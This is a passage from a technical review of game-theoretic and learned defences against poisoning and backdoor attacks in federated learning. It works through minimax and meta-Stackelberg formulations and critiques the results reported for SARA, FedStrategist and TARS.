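A small game shows how this differs from averaging. In each round the server applies rule A or rule B, the attackers use attack 1 or attack 2, and the entries give the resulting accuracy:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
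|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Rule B | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If the server must stick to one rule, B is safer because it guarantees an accuracy of 0.40, while A guarantees only 0.30. The server can guarantee more by choosing between them at random. If it plays A with probability p, the expected accuracy is 0.4 + 0.5p under attack 1 and 0.8 − 0.5p under attack 2. Both equal 0.60 at p = 0.4. No other mixture guarantees as much, and attackers who use each attack half the time hold every defence to 0.60.

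Now suppose the operator instead maximises average accuracy, with a prior of 0.7 on attack 1. Rule A has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72, and B has 0.52, so the operator chooses A. If the attackers always use attack 2, accuracy is 0.30. The prior doesn't need to be exact, however, because A beats the random mixture as long as attack 1 occurs more than half the time.

Randomising also has no benefit under average-case training. For a fixed prior over attacks, the expected accuracy of a random mixture of defence rules is a weighted average of their individual expected accuracies, so it cannot exceed that of the best rule.

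The guarantee of 0.60 holds only if the attackers must act before they know the server's choice. If they see each round's draw first, they answer A with attack 2 and B with attack 1, and expected accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.36, below the 0.40 from always using B. A server can avoid this by drawing only after the clients' updates have arrived. It loses this protection if it announces the drawn rule at the start of the round, or if it keeps one draw for many rounds and attackers work it out from changes in the shared model.

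Learned policies don't necessarily randomise their choices. TD3, which Li and colleagues use, produces a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. The state comes from the shared model, which the server sends to every client it samples. Attackers with an up-to-date copy of the policy could therefore predict the settings it chooses.

The example also treats rounds as independent. In real training, a bad round changes the model that later rounds start from, so an average accuracy of 0.60 per round may not produce a final model with that accuracy. The objectives therefore use J, the reward over the whole run.

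### Letting the attackers respond

Some attacks, such as RL and BRL, adapt to the defence, so the policy may face stronger attacks than those in a fixed list. A Stackelberg game accounts for this by having the server commit to a policy first. An attacker of type ξ then chooses the parameters φ of its attack policy to maximise its own total reward, K(θ, φ, ξ).

If the attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the server's, the attacker's best response is also the worst case for the server. In the small game, the server could publish the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and still get 0.60, as long as it hid the individual draws. If the rewards aren't opposites, the best response may be less harmful than the worst case. Someone planting a backdoor usually wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs, because otherwise nobody will deploy it. A server that prepared for a severe loss of accuracy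 would be guarding against an outcome this attacker wants to avoid.

The server usually doesn't know which type it faces. The Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium handles this by averaging over types while letting each type respond to the policy:

max over θ of E[J(θ, φ*(ξ), ξ)], with ξ drawn from Q,
where φ*(ξ) maximises K(θ, φ, ξ) for each type ξ

J now has φ as an extra argument because the server's reward depends on what the attacker has learned to do. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) object that this equilibrium fixes the server's policy before training starts, so the server makes no use of what the attackers' behaviour during training reveals about their type. The policy still reacts to the current state of the shared model, but its parameters stay the same.

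The standard remedy is for the server to assign a probability to each type and update it by Bayes' rule. In the small game, if the server starts with a probability of 0.7 on attack 1 and observes something four times as likely under attack 2 as under attack 1, the probability of attack 1 falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.37. The expected accuracy is then 0.52 for A and 0.65 for B, so the server switches to B.

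Game theorists call the corresponding solution a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Pan and colleagues consider it impractical because the Bayesian update requires a sum or integral over a very large space, and because finding equilibria is hard even in small games with hidden information. Their formula also requires the probability of the malicious updates under each type, but the server doesn't know which updates are malicious.

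### Committing to a way of adapting

The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium replaces explicit beliefs with further training. The server commits to a starting policy and a procedure for adjusting it once the real run is under way. In Li and colleagues' version, the procedure is one step of gradient ascent:

θ′ = θ + η · (estimated gradient of J from the observed run)

Here η is the size of the step. The run carries traces of the attack, so the step differs from one type to another even though the server never identifies the type. The objective is the same as before, but with the adapted policy θ′ in place of θ:

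max over θ of E[J(θ′, φ*(ξ), ξ)], with ξ drawn from Q,
where φ*(ξ) maximises the expected value of K(θ′, φ, ξ) for each type ξ

Pan and colleagues give a more general definition in which the server also optimises the adjustment procedure. In practice they fix that procedure as one or more gradient steps, so the server optimises only the starting policy.

The small game shows what this buys. Let the server start by playing A with probability p. Each unit of p changes the expected accuracy by 0.5, upwards under attack 1 and downwards under attack 2. A gradient step with η = 0.8 therefore raises p by 0.4 under attack 1 and lowers it by 0.4 under attack 2, within the limits of 0 and 1. If the attackers keep to one attack, the results are as follows:

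| Policy | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average with a prior of 0.7 on attack 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| p = 0.4, no adaptation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Start at p = 0.6, then adapt | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Start at p = 0.4, then adapt | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Adaptation helps under both attacks and moves the best starting point for the average from 1 to 0.6. A policy that started at 1, always playing A, would only get down to 0.6 after one step against attack 2.

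The last two rows also show that the meta-Stackelberg objective averages over attack types and takes the attacker's best response only within each type. It therefore favours starting at 0.6, whereas a minimax over all attacks would favour 0.4, which guarantees 0.80. Li and colleagues' list of symbols describes the objective as the "worst-case" expected reward over all attack types, but the formula beside their convergence result is an average. With more types, the average can hide a serious weakness. If five types are equally likely, a policy that scores 0.75 against four of them and 0.10 against the fifth averages 0.62, which beats a policy that scores 0.60 against all five.

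How much this matters depends on what counts as a type. If one type is "any untargeted attack" and another is "any backdoor attack", the objective averages just two worst cases, so a poor result on either noticeably lowers the average. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) use close to this reasoning in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*. They train against attacks learned by reinforcement learning because a policy that withstands these may also withstand weaker ones. The argument requires the learned attacker to find something close to the strongest attack. In the 2024 experiments, the attacker controlled only three numbers, and all the malicious clients under one attacker had to act identically. This left far fewer options than the theory, which lets the attacker choose model updates freely.

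The definition also favours the server because it measures reward over a complete run under the adapted policy, as if training restarted once the server had finished adapting. In a real system, the server adapts during the same run that the attackers are poisoning, and any damage they do before it finishes adapting stays in the model.

The attacker in the training algorithm is weaker still. The server adapts first, and the attacker then learns to beat the adapted policy. The attacker doesn't learn to mislead the server into adapting in the wrong direction.

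### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that their method reaches what they call an ε-first-order equilibrium. Roughly, this is a pair of policies at which neither side can gain much by a small change. Without limits on the parameters, the condition is that both gradients are short:

‖gradient of J with respect to θ‖ ≤ ε and ‖gradient of K with respect to φ‖ ≤ ε

Here J and K are the expected rewards after adaptation. The definition requires the condition to hold under each attack type separately, but the proofs establish it for the server's average over types. The average must be the intended version, because the condition for each type can fail even in the small game, where attack 1 always favours more of A and attack 2 always favours more of B.

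The theorem gives three costs:

- The number of times the server updates its policy grows as ε⁻².
- The number of sample runs needed for each update grows as ε⁻⁴.
- The number of training steps for the attacker within each update grows only as log(1/ε).

Halving ε therefore takes four times as many updates and 16 times as many samples per update, or 64 times as many samples overall. Each sample is a simulated training run of up to several hundred rounds. An operator can't use these growth rates to plan how much computation training will need, because they leave out constants that nobody has measured for this problem.

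The result holds on average over the randomness in training and applies to at least one of the policies produced during training. The algorithm returns the last policy, which may not be one of these. The analysis also ignores the error that comes from sampling only some attack types in each update, though Li and colleagues do not expect this to change the rates. In their experiments, they use a simpler algorithm without the second derivatives that appear in the version they analyse.

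#### Strictly opposed rewards

The theorem assumes that the server's reward is a negative multiple of the attacker's, plus a constant. This makes the gradient much easier to calculate. When the server changes its policy, the attacker's best response changes too, and the gradient should include the effect of that change on the server's reward. Under the theorem's assumption, this effect vanishes at the attacker's optimum, but otherwise calculating it requires second derivatives of the attacker's reward.

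The zero-sum assumption suits untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a high loss and the server a low one, but it fits backdoors badly. Pan and colleagues describe a backdoor attacker as minimising a weighted sum of the loss on ordinary inputs and the loss on triggered inputs, where the attacker's label counts as the correct answer for triggered inputs. A change that improves the model only on ordinary inputs therefore benefits both sides. BFL's success against FedAvg without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs is also evidence against the assumption.

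An operator could force the condition to hold by defining the server's reward as the negative of the attacker's. But the attacker is rewarded when the model performs well on ordinary inputs, so the server would be rewarded for making the model perform worse on them.

Pan and colleagues state that backdoor attacks meet the condition, but the appendix they refer to contains no argument for this. Li and colleagues make the claim only for untargeted attacks. The theorem has therefore not been shown to apply to backdoors, and the gradient used in training may omit a term that matters.

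#### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

This condition rules out false peaks. For the attacker's reward, it requires a constant μ > 0 such that

‖gradient of K with respect to φ‖² ≥ 2μ · (max over φ of K − K)

Under this condition, K must be close to its maximum if the gradient is close to zero. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore can't get stuck at a mediocre attack, so the theorem can treat the trained attacker as a best response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition has no theoretical justification in this setting. They rely on an earlier experiment in which the rewards in a similar kind of reinforcement learning appeared to satisfy the condition.

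They also impose the same inequality on the server's reward J, again with a maximum over φ, which conflicts with the assumption of opposed rewards. At the attacker's best response, the gradient of K is zero, and so is the gradient of J, because J is a negative multiple of K plus a constant. The inequality for J then implies that the attack is the best possible one for the server, while the opposed rewards imply that it is the worst. Both can be true only if the attacker's choice doesn't affect the server's reward.

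The maximum in the inequality for J should probably be a minimum. The convergence proof uses the maximum, however, so correcting the assumption means reworking the proof. The theorem may well still hold after the correction, but as stated it covers only games in which the attacker's policy makes no difference.

#### Smoothness

The theorem also requires gradients that change gradually as either side adjusts its policy. Aggregation rules can respond abruptly, since Krum may switch to another client's update after a tiny change in one of them, and a trimmed mean discards a whole number of values. If both sides choose their actions with some randomness, the expected reward can still be smooth because the jumps average out. The theory describes randomised policies, but TD3 trains deterministic ones, so the jumps aren't averaged out in this way.

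#### Why a first-order point is not a worst-case guarantee

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not show how well the policy defends. A small gradient means only that small changes to the policy don't help much, which can also be true of a poor policy. For instance, a policy network may get stuck giving the same output even when its parameters change slightly. Its gradient is then zero, so it meets the server's half of the condition however badly it performs. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition would exclude such cases, but the theorem assumes it only for changes to the attack, not the defence.

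Pan and colleagues chose this weaker goal because even a locally optimal solution may not exist in a game with opposed rewards. A first-order equilibrium always exists if the sets of possible parameters are bounded, closed and convex, which gives some reason to expect training to converge. But an operator who wants to know the worst-case accuracy has to measure it by attacking the trained policy.

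### A minimax game that can be solved exactly

FedBBA takes the opposite approach, with a game simple enough to solve on paper. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, give each client a weight that depends on its past behaviour and on how unusual its update looks. For the game, they assume that an update looks more unusual in direct proportion to ρᵢ, the share of client i's data that the attacker has poisoned:

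wᵢ = (tᵢ − λρᵢ) / Σⱼ (tⱼ − λρⱼ)

Here tᵢ is the client's reputation plus a fixed threshold, and λ sets how heavily the server penalises suspicious updates. The attackers choose ρᵢ to maximise the sum of wᵢρᵢ over the malicious clients, and the server chooses λ to minimise it. Poisoning more data strengthens the backdoor but lowers the client's weight.

Wehbi and colleagues replace the denominator with a constant C, because otherwise each client's weight depends on what all the others do. The contribution of each malicious client then becomes (tᵢρᵢ − λρᵢ²)/C, and the attacker's best choice is

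ρᵢ = tᵢ / 2λ, or 1 if that is smaller

This simplified game provably has a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. The saddle point is a true minimax solution, unlike the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, but only for this surrogate game.

The approximation makes a modest difference. Consider an example with ten clients, three of them malicious, where tᵢ = 1 for every client and λ = 1. In the surrogate game, the attackers poison half their data and do a total harm of 0.075. With the original weights, they do best by poisoning about 54%, which raises the harm by nearly a fifth, to 0.089.

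A more serious limitation is that the attackers have only one decision to make. They can't change the direction or size of their updates to look normal, or build up a reputation by behaving well before they attack. The server's decision is also too simple. A larger λ always reduces the harm in the formula, so the server should choose the highest value allowed, whatever the attackers do. Wehbi and colleagues note that a high λ risks penalising honest clients, but the formula leaves this risk out. They tune the upper limit by hand and set it to 1.0, so the only decision with a real trade-off is made outside the game.

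On two traffic-sign datasets, Wehbi and colleagues report that backdoors succeeded on about 1% to 11% of triggered inputs under FedBBA, compared with 23% to 76% under two earlier defences. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95% to 98%. In these tests the attackers chose how much data to poison by solving the same game, so the results don't cover attackers who use options outside it.

### Is worst-case training too cautious?

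Preparing for the worst case can lower performance under milder conditions. In the small game, if attackers only ever use attack 1, the mixture that guarantees 0.60 scores 0.30 less than rule A, which would score 0.90. The clipped median has a similar drawback in Li and colleagues' tests. Its accuracy stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 in all seven conditions, including the one with no attack, where plain FedAvg reached 0.71. Most systems are probably not under attack most of the time, so a permanent loss of this size could do more harm than occasional poisoning.

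Li and colleagues raise this objection to earlier defences based on Stackelberg games, which they call conservative and lacking adaptability. They instead train the policy against strong attacks and then let it adapt to the actual attack. Under IPM on MNIST, the pre-trained policy had an accuracy of 0.61 without adaptation. In another test with the same attack and number of rounds, their adaptive defence reached 0.90, about the same as FedAvg with no attack. Adaptation from a random starting policy reached only 0.41, so pre-training helped too.

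These results support adaptation more clearly than they support the claim that the policy is over-cautious without it. With the pre-trained policy and no adaptation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.13, barely above guessing, whereas an over-cautious policy should at least have protected the model. Li and colleagues blame differences between the simulator and the real system, which is more plausible. This explanation also means that worst-case training in a simulator doesn't by itself provide a minimum level of protection in the real system.

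Adapting to one attack can reduce accuracy if the attackers then switch to another. Suppose the server in the small game starts at p = 0.4 and responds to attack 1 by raising p to 0.8. Its expected accuracy is 0.80 if the attackers continue, but only 0.40 if they switch to attack 2 before it can adapt back. More generally, a step that changes p by δ gives an expected accuracy of 0.60 + 0.5δ against attackers who continue and 0.60 − 0.5δ against attackers who switch. The meta-Stackelberg definition keeps the attack type fixed for the whole run, so its objective includes the gain from a larger step but not the loss, unless the operator adds switching attackers to the attack set as a separate type.

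## Letting the policy pick one aggregation rule per round

The simplest defence policy leaves the existing aggregation rules unchanged and only chooses which one to apply in each round. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues shows roughly how much this could gain. Using FLTrust throughout averages 0.657 accuracy across the four attacks. Using the best of the five rules against each attack would average 0.709, about five percentage points more, but a real server has to choose without being told which attack it faces.

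### A switch written by hand

A server can also choose a rule each round without a learned policy. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, Alhelou, Singh and Wang describe a hand-written switch for intrusion detection in industrial networks. The server measures the length of each client's parameter vector and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these lengths. If any length exceeds μ + σ, the server uses Krum; otherwise it uses FedAvg. They tested the switch on five Raspberry Pi computers, two of them malicious. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed intrusions and false alarms, averaged 0.828 under attack and 0.837 without attacks.

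Switching between FedAvg and Krum is meant to save time, because FedAvg took one second per round on this system and Krum took eight. Alhelou and colleagues put the saving at 44–56%. However, the server used Krum in three of the four rounds they report, and the check takes two to three seconds. By their timings, those four rounds averaged about eight seconds, the same as using Krum every time. Switching would save time only if the server could use FedAvg in most rounds.

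An aggregation rule that checks only the length of updates misses attackers who match the honest clients' lengths. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that many defences said to need no knowledge of the attack contain a hidden assumption of this kind. A learned policy is meant to avoid such assumptions by judging each rule on its results.

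### SARA: choosing by average reward

SARA, which Hu, Zhang and Li (2025) presented in *Adapting Aggregation Rule for Robust Federated Learning under Dynamic Attacks*, treats the choice as a bandit problem. It uses a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for options the server has seldom tried. In the textbook form, the score of rule a in round t is

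score(a) = r̄ₐ + c · √(ln t / nₐ)

where r̄ₐ is the rule's average reward, nₐ is the number of times the server has used it, and c sets how much the server explores. The server applies the rule with the highest score.

Suppose the reward is accuracy, c is 0.3, and the server has completed 20 rounds. It has used the median 14 times with an average reward of 0.60, Krum four times with 0.50, and FedAvg twice with 0.30. The bonuses are 0.14, 0.26 and 0.37, so the scores are 0.74, 0.76 and 0.67. The server uses Krum next because it has the highest score. Krum's average reward is lower than the median's, but its bonus is larger because four trials are weaker evidence than 14.

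According to Hu and colleagues, SARA monitors the system's performance and adjusts "relevant modules within the aggregation rules". *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) gives a simpler description, treating each complete rule as one option. The learning works the same way whether the options are whole rules or parts of them. Hu and colleagues tested SARA on two datasets under two attack scenarios and report that it kept the model robust with negligible extra computation.

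A bandit without a state can compare rules only by their average rewards, which change slowly. If a rule has averaged 0.60 over 100 rounds and a new attack cuts its reward to 0.10, its average takes another 25 rounds to fall to 0.50. Exploration bonuses aside, the server may keep choosing it until then over a rule that reliably earns 0.50. Giving recent rewards more weight shortens the delay but makes the averages noisier. The usual guarantees for UCB also assume that each rule's reward distribution stays fixed, an assumption that adaptive attackers can violate.

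### FedStrategist: choosing from the current updates

FedStrategist is a contextual bandit, meaning that the server observes a state before it chooses. It receives the round's updates first and computes three numbers from them:

- The variance of the updates' lengths, which rises when a few clients send very long updates.
- The average cosine similarity between pairs of updates, which falls when clients disagree about direction.
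- The length of the mean update.

The policy then applies FedAvg, the median or Krum. Haque and colleagues expected a good policy to use FedAvg when the updates have similar lengths and directions, Krum when their lengths vary a lot, and the median when their directions differ. Differing directions are an ambiguous signal, since honest clients with non-i.i.d. data also produce them.

The learning algorithm is LinUCB, which extends UCB by predicting each rule's reward from the state:

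score(a) = xᵀθ̂ₐ + α · √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

Here x is the list of three measurements, and θ̂ₐ holds the three weights the server has learned for rule a. The first term, a weighted sum of the measurements, is the predicted reward. The second term is the exploration bonus, which is large when the server has little experience of that rule in similar states. The matrix Aₐ records the states in which the server has used the rule. Haque and colleagues set α to 1.5.

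In the standard version, Aₐ starts as the identity matrix, and the server adds xxᵀ to it each time it uses the rule. If the state were a single number that always equalled 1, the bonus after n uses would be 1.5/√(1 + n), falling from 1.5 for an untried rule to 0.87 after two uses and 0.22 after 46. With real states, the server can learn that a rule works well when updates agree and badly when they don't, whereas SARA would average the two cases together.

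After each round, the rule's reward is the gain in accuracy minus a charge for using it:

R = (Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁) − λ · Cₐ

The server measures accuracy on its own small validation set. The penalty Cₐ is 0.1 for FedAvg, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

#### Results

Haque and colleagues tested FedStrategist on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. A parameter β controls how similar the clients' data are. At 0.1 a client may hold only a few of the ten classes, and at 10 the data are nearly i.i.d. In the standard attack, malicious clients enlarge their updates about fivefold. In the stealth attack, they match the average length of the honest updates, which makes the first of the three measurements useless. These are the final accuracies with λ = 0.5:

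| Test | FedStrategist | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven data (β = 0.1), standard attack | 28.7% | 27.4% | 10.0% |
| Moderately uneven data (β = 0.5), stealth attack | 38.8% | 33.3% | 21.4% |
| Nearly even data (β = 10), standard attack | 44.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

FedAvg reached 20.2% in the first test and 39.4% in the second.

Haque and colleagues conclude that the learned policy outperforms any single fixed rule across diverse scenarios. The table supports this only for the very uneven data, where the policy leads the median by 1.35 points. The reported spreads cover the last ten rounds, not repeated runs, so they don't show whether a second run would give the same ranking. All the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, on which Li and colleagues reached about 71% with FedAvg and no attack, though with a different set-up. Longer training could change the ranking.

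Haque and colleagues designed the third test to suit Krum, with honest updates close together and malicious ones far away. The median still beat Krum by 4.4 points, and the agent matched the median's score, although they report that Krum was the best fixed rule and that the agent learned to follow it. Krum's weak result is unsurprising because it keeps only one update, even when nearly all of them are honest and useful.

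#### The stealth attack

FedAvg had the highest accuracy under the stealth attack, slightly ahead of FedStrategist. Haque and colleagues argue that FedAvg's model was nevertheless compromised, and that the agent gave up a little accuracy for a safer model. Their record of the agent's choices contradicts this, because the agent used FedAvg in 92–94% of rounds at each of the four values of λ they tested, between 0.1 and 2.0.

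The percentages fit a run of 50 rounds, in which 94% is 47 rounds and 92% is 46, so making λ twenty times larger changed the choice in about one round. The three or four rounds with other rules may have been just exploration. FedStrategist beat the median by 5.6 points in this test because it ran FedAvg nearly all the time.

That may have been the right choice. In the standard attack, as Haque and colleagues describe it, malicious clients enlarge their ordinary updates without reversing them. If five of 20 clients send updates that are five times too long, they contribute 25 of the 40 units of length in the average, or 62.5%, so the model learns mostly from their data. If the stealth attack keeps the same direction and corrects only the length, their share falls to 25%, the same as five honest clients would contribute. There would then be little poison to filter out, and the median and Krum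 would mainly discard useful information.

Haque and colleagues include no run without attackers and measure damage only by accuracy, so their test can't show whether the attack harmed FedAvg's model or whether any other choice would have protected it.

### Rewards that favour no defence

The formula implies that a higher λ makes the policy more risk-seeking. The robust rules have the highest costs, so raising λ pushes the agent towards FedAvg. At λ = 0.1, the median's weighted cost is 0.03 higher than FedAvg's, and Krum's is 0.07 higher. At λ = 2.0, these differences are 0.6 and 1.4. Haque and colleagues describe the opposite effect, with low values of λ producing a risk-seeking policy and high values a risk-averse one.

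The strength of this push depends on the units in which the reward measures accuracy. In the stealth test, accuracy rose from roughly 10% to 39% over 50 rounds, an average of about 0.6 percentage points per round. If the reward uses a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain is 0.006, and even at λ = 0.1 the extra penalty for using the median is five times as large. The reward would then give the agent almost no incentive to use a robust rule. If the reward uses percentage points, the extra penalty for the median is about equal to the average gain at λ = 2.0.

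The costs are a sensible measure of computing time, since FedAvg took one second and Krum eight seconds on the Raspberry Pi system, the same ratio as 0.1 to 0.8. But this means λ sets the penalty for computing time. To represent risk aversion, it would need to penalise the server for accepting unfiltered updates, for instance with a cost that is highest for FedAvg.

Even with λ at zero, a reward based on accuracy can favour having no defence. When nobody attacks, the model usually learns a little more slowly under robust rules than under FedAvg, so an agent trained only on rounds without attacks will learn to prefer FedAvg. Backdoors make this worse, because a server that checks accuracy only on clean data would not penalise FedAvg for producing a model with a working backdoor.

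Rewarding the change in accuracy also makes the reward depend on where the round started. Suppose FedAvg lets an attack through and accuracy drops from 0.40 to 0.25. The server then uses Krum, and accuracy recovers to 0.38. Krum earns a reward of 0.13 before costs, while a median that had kept the model at 0.40 would have earned nothing. Rewards also tend to be high in early rounds, when accuracy rises quickly under almost any workable rule. Including the previous accuracy in the state would help the agent allow for this, but it isn't one of FedStrategist's three measurements.

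### TARS: Q-learning with trust scores

TARS (Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selector) has accuracy in its state and also looks beyond the current round. Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries*, give each client a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how much worse the client's model does than the shared model on validation data, on the cosine similarity between the two, and on whether the distance between them exceeds a threshold. The server smooths the score over time:

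trust ← m · (old trust) + (1 − m) · (this round's score)

All clients start with a trust of 1, and m sets how long the server remembers past behaviour.

The state consists of the model's previous accuracy, its previous loss and the clients' average trust. The action is one rule from a list that includes rules such as Krum, the median and FLTrust. The reward is a weighted combination of the new model's results and the average trust:

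R = a₁ · accuracy − a₂ · loss + a₃ · (average trust)

The server learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from using rule a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each round it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [R + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, η is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose the current estimate is 5.0, the reward is 0.8, the best estimate in the next state is 5.0 and γ = 0.9. The target value is then 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.3, so with η = 0.1 the estimate rises to 5.03. A bandit would update its estimate using only the reward of 0.8. The server usually picks the rule with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks during training.

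The server computes trust from the clients' submissions before it applies any rule, so the trust term has the same value whichever rule the agent chooses. The choice can affect only later trust scores, through its effect on the shared model. This makes the term less useful than Ahmed and colleagues claim for teaching the agent to avoid rules that let untrustworthy clients in.

The cosine test has a similar weakness because it compares a client's whole model with the shared model, and one round of training changes a model only slightly. If the shared model's parameter vector has length 10 and a client moves it by 0.5 in any direction, the cosine lies between 0.9987 and 1. FLTrust avoids this by comparing each client's update with the server's own update.

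Ahmed and colleagues report results for ten clients, two of them malicious, after 30 rounds with non-i.i.d. data. The attacks were label flipping, in which malicious clients change the labels of their training data, and random noise. The comparison includes SARA:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.3% | 41.2% |
| Trimmed mean or median | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Krum | 83.6% | 58.7% |
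| SARA | 94.8% | 76.9% |
| FLTrust | 95.2% | 77.6% |
| TARS | 97.7% | 80.5% |

In the reported figures, SARA did slightly worse than FLTrust alone, and TARS did about three points better. These figures deserve little weight because Ahmed and colleagues write that their numbers agree with the cited literature or come from "careful synthesis of referenced figures". That would be an odd way to describe measurements from their own runs, so it is unclear which numbers, if any, they measured.

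Other figures raise doubts too. Ahmed and colleagues report that TARS chose the best rule in 93.6% of rounds on MNIST, or about 28 of 30, which leaves only two rounds for mistakes and random trials. If the server divided each of the three state variables into just three levels, a table for four rules would have 108 entries, and a 30-round run would update at most 30 of them. Ahmed and colleagues' algorithm updates its table during the run itself, though the agent could have learned in earlier runs. In the same comparison, the fixed rules counted as best in 11.3%, 41.2%, 39.7% and 67.8% of rounds. These shares add up to 160%, so more than one rule must count as best in some rounds, which makes a high score easier to reach.

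Ahmed and colleagues also name an attack in which malicious clients behave honestly at first and start attacking later, but they give no separate results for it. Trust scores with a long memory could fall too slowly to counter this attack. With m = 0.9, a client that has full trust and then scores zero every round still has a trust of 0.59 after five rounds. If two clients out of ten do this, the average trust in the state falls only from 1.00 to 0.98 in the first round of the attack.

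### Trying out rules during an attack

SARA, FedStrategist and TARS all learn while the real model is training, so every trial of a bad rule affects that model. The damage can be severe when the list of rules includes FedAvg, because a single malicious client can make a plain average equal any value it chooses, as Blanchard and colleagues proved. One trial of FedAvg during an attack can therefore undo all the earlier training. LinUCB's exploration bonus makes such trials more likely when the state looks unfamiliar, as it probably will in the first round of a new attack.

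The server could reduce this risk by keeping an earlier copy of the model and returning to it when accuracy collapses. That works for sudden damage but not for gradual attacks like those of Fang and colleagues.

For short-term rewards, the server may be able to compare the rules directly instead of experimenting over many rounds. It already has every client's update, so it can apply each rule to the same updates, test the resulting models on its validation data and keep the best one. With three rules, this takes three aggregations and three tests per round, and the server can discard poor candidates before they become the shared model. The bandit's remaining advantage is that it avoids this computation. The comparison still doesn't detect backdoors or show how a rule affects later rounds. To learn these later effects without risking the real model, the server has to train its policy in a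 simulator beforehand.

### The limits of the list

A policy that picks one rule per round can beat each of its rules over a whole run, because different rules may be best in different rounds. Within a round, though, it can do no better than the best rule on its list. In the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the best of the four rules other than FLTrust reaches an accuracy of only 0.115 under the RL attack. Switching between these four might disrupt an attack trained against a fixed rule, but nothing in those results suggests that any of them is a good defence.

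FedStrategist chooses from just three rules, and one of them, FedAvg, offers no protection. Replacing it with norm clipping would be an improvement, because clipping takes almost no extra time and directly counters a standard attack that works by making updates too long. Adding FLTrust would also help, since the server already holds validation data that could probably serve as root data too.

With more rules to choose from, the server needs more rounds to try them all. Most rules also have settings, such as the number of values that a trimmed mean discards. Three aggregation rules with five settings each make 15 options, and trying every option just twice would take 30 rounds, the full length of the TARS experiments.

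Some attacks require more than one defence at once. Yue and colleagues consider attackers who split into groups within a single round, one planting a backdoor while another tries to lower overall accuracy. A rule that stops one group may let the other through, and changing rules in the next round only changes which group succeeds. One group can also send decoy updates to keep the server from detecting the others.

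Yue and colleagues' defence chooses adaptively among existing aggregation rules, for a server that doesn't know how the attackers operate or how many there are. They report that it improves average performance and reduces the worst failures. They also designed an attack called Trapsetter, which steers the server towards a model that is close to the original but performs poorly. It increased attack impact by 5–15% compared with earlier methods and remained effective against the adaptive defence.

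A bandit can also choose among clients instead of rules. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) uses one in decentralised learning, where there is no server and each participant decides which neighbours to trust. With a central server, the list of rules can include combinations, such as norm clipping followed by the median. The number of combinations grows quickly, which is one reason to use policies with continuous actions that adjust several defences at once.

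## Letting the policy weight clients and tune several defences

A policy that outputs numbers can adjust several defences in the same round instead of picking one rule from a list. One of the two main designs, the meta-Stackelberg policy of Li and colleagues, sets how strongly the server clips, trims and repairs, and treats every client alike. The other, AdaAggRL by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, which outscored five fixed rules, gives each client its own weight.

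### Three settings for the whole round

In each round, the meta-Stackelberg policy sets a norm threshold for clipping, a trimming rate for the trimmed mean, and either a ceiling for NeuroClip or a pruning rate. The norm threshold can range from zero to that round's largest update norm.

Having the policy output the next shared model directly would cover every possible aggregation rule, but Li and colleagues judged that it would take too much time and memory. The policy would have to choose a value for every model parameter in every round, and ResNet-18, the network they train on CIFAR-10, has about 11 million parameters.

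The policy sets only three numbers, so it can't treat clients differently. A client that has sent harmful updates for 20 rounds gets the same threshold as every other client. The policy also can't compare updates with root data as FLTrust does, although Li and colleagues note that other defences could replace the ones they chose. With ten clients per round, the trimming rate can produce only five different results, because the trimmed mean drops between zero and four values at each end.

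The policy's input is just as limited, consisting of only the last two hidden layers of the shared model. It doesn't include the round's updates, so the policy can't distinguish a round with three malicious clients from a round with none, and it can react to an attack only after the attack has changed the model. The range of the norm threshold may also be a weakness, because the longest update could be malicious. If the policy outputs the threshold as a fraction of that update's length, a client that makes the update 100 times longer also makes the threshold 100 times higher.

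### Results on familiar attacks

Li and colleagues trained one version of the policy, which they call meta-RL, on no attack, IPM, LMP, BFL and DBA. They then let it adapt during the real run. The last two rows of this table are mixtures of attacks that the policy had met only one at a time. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary inputs and then backdoor accuracy, for CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds:

| Attack | Clipped median | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Learned policy |
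|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 / 0.121 | 0.710 / 0.106 | 0.705 / 0.100 |
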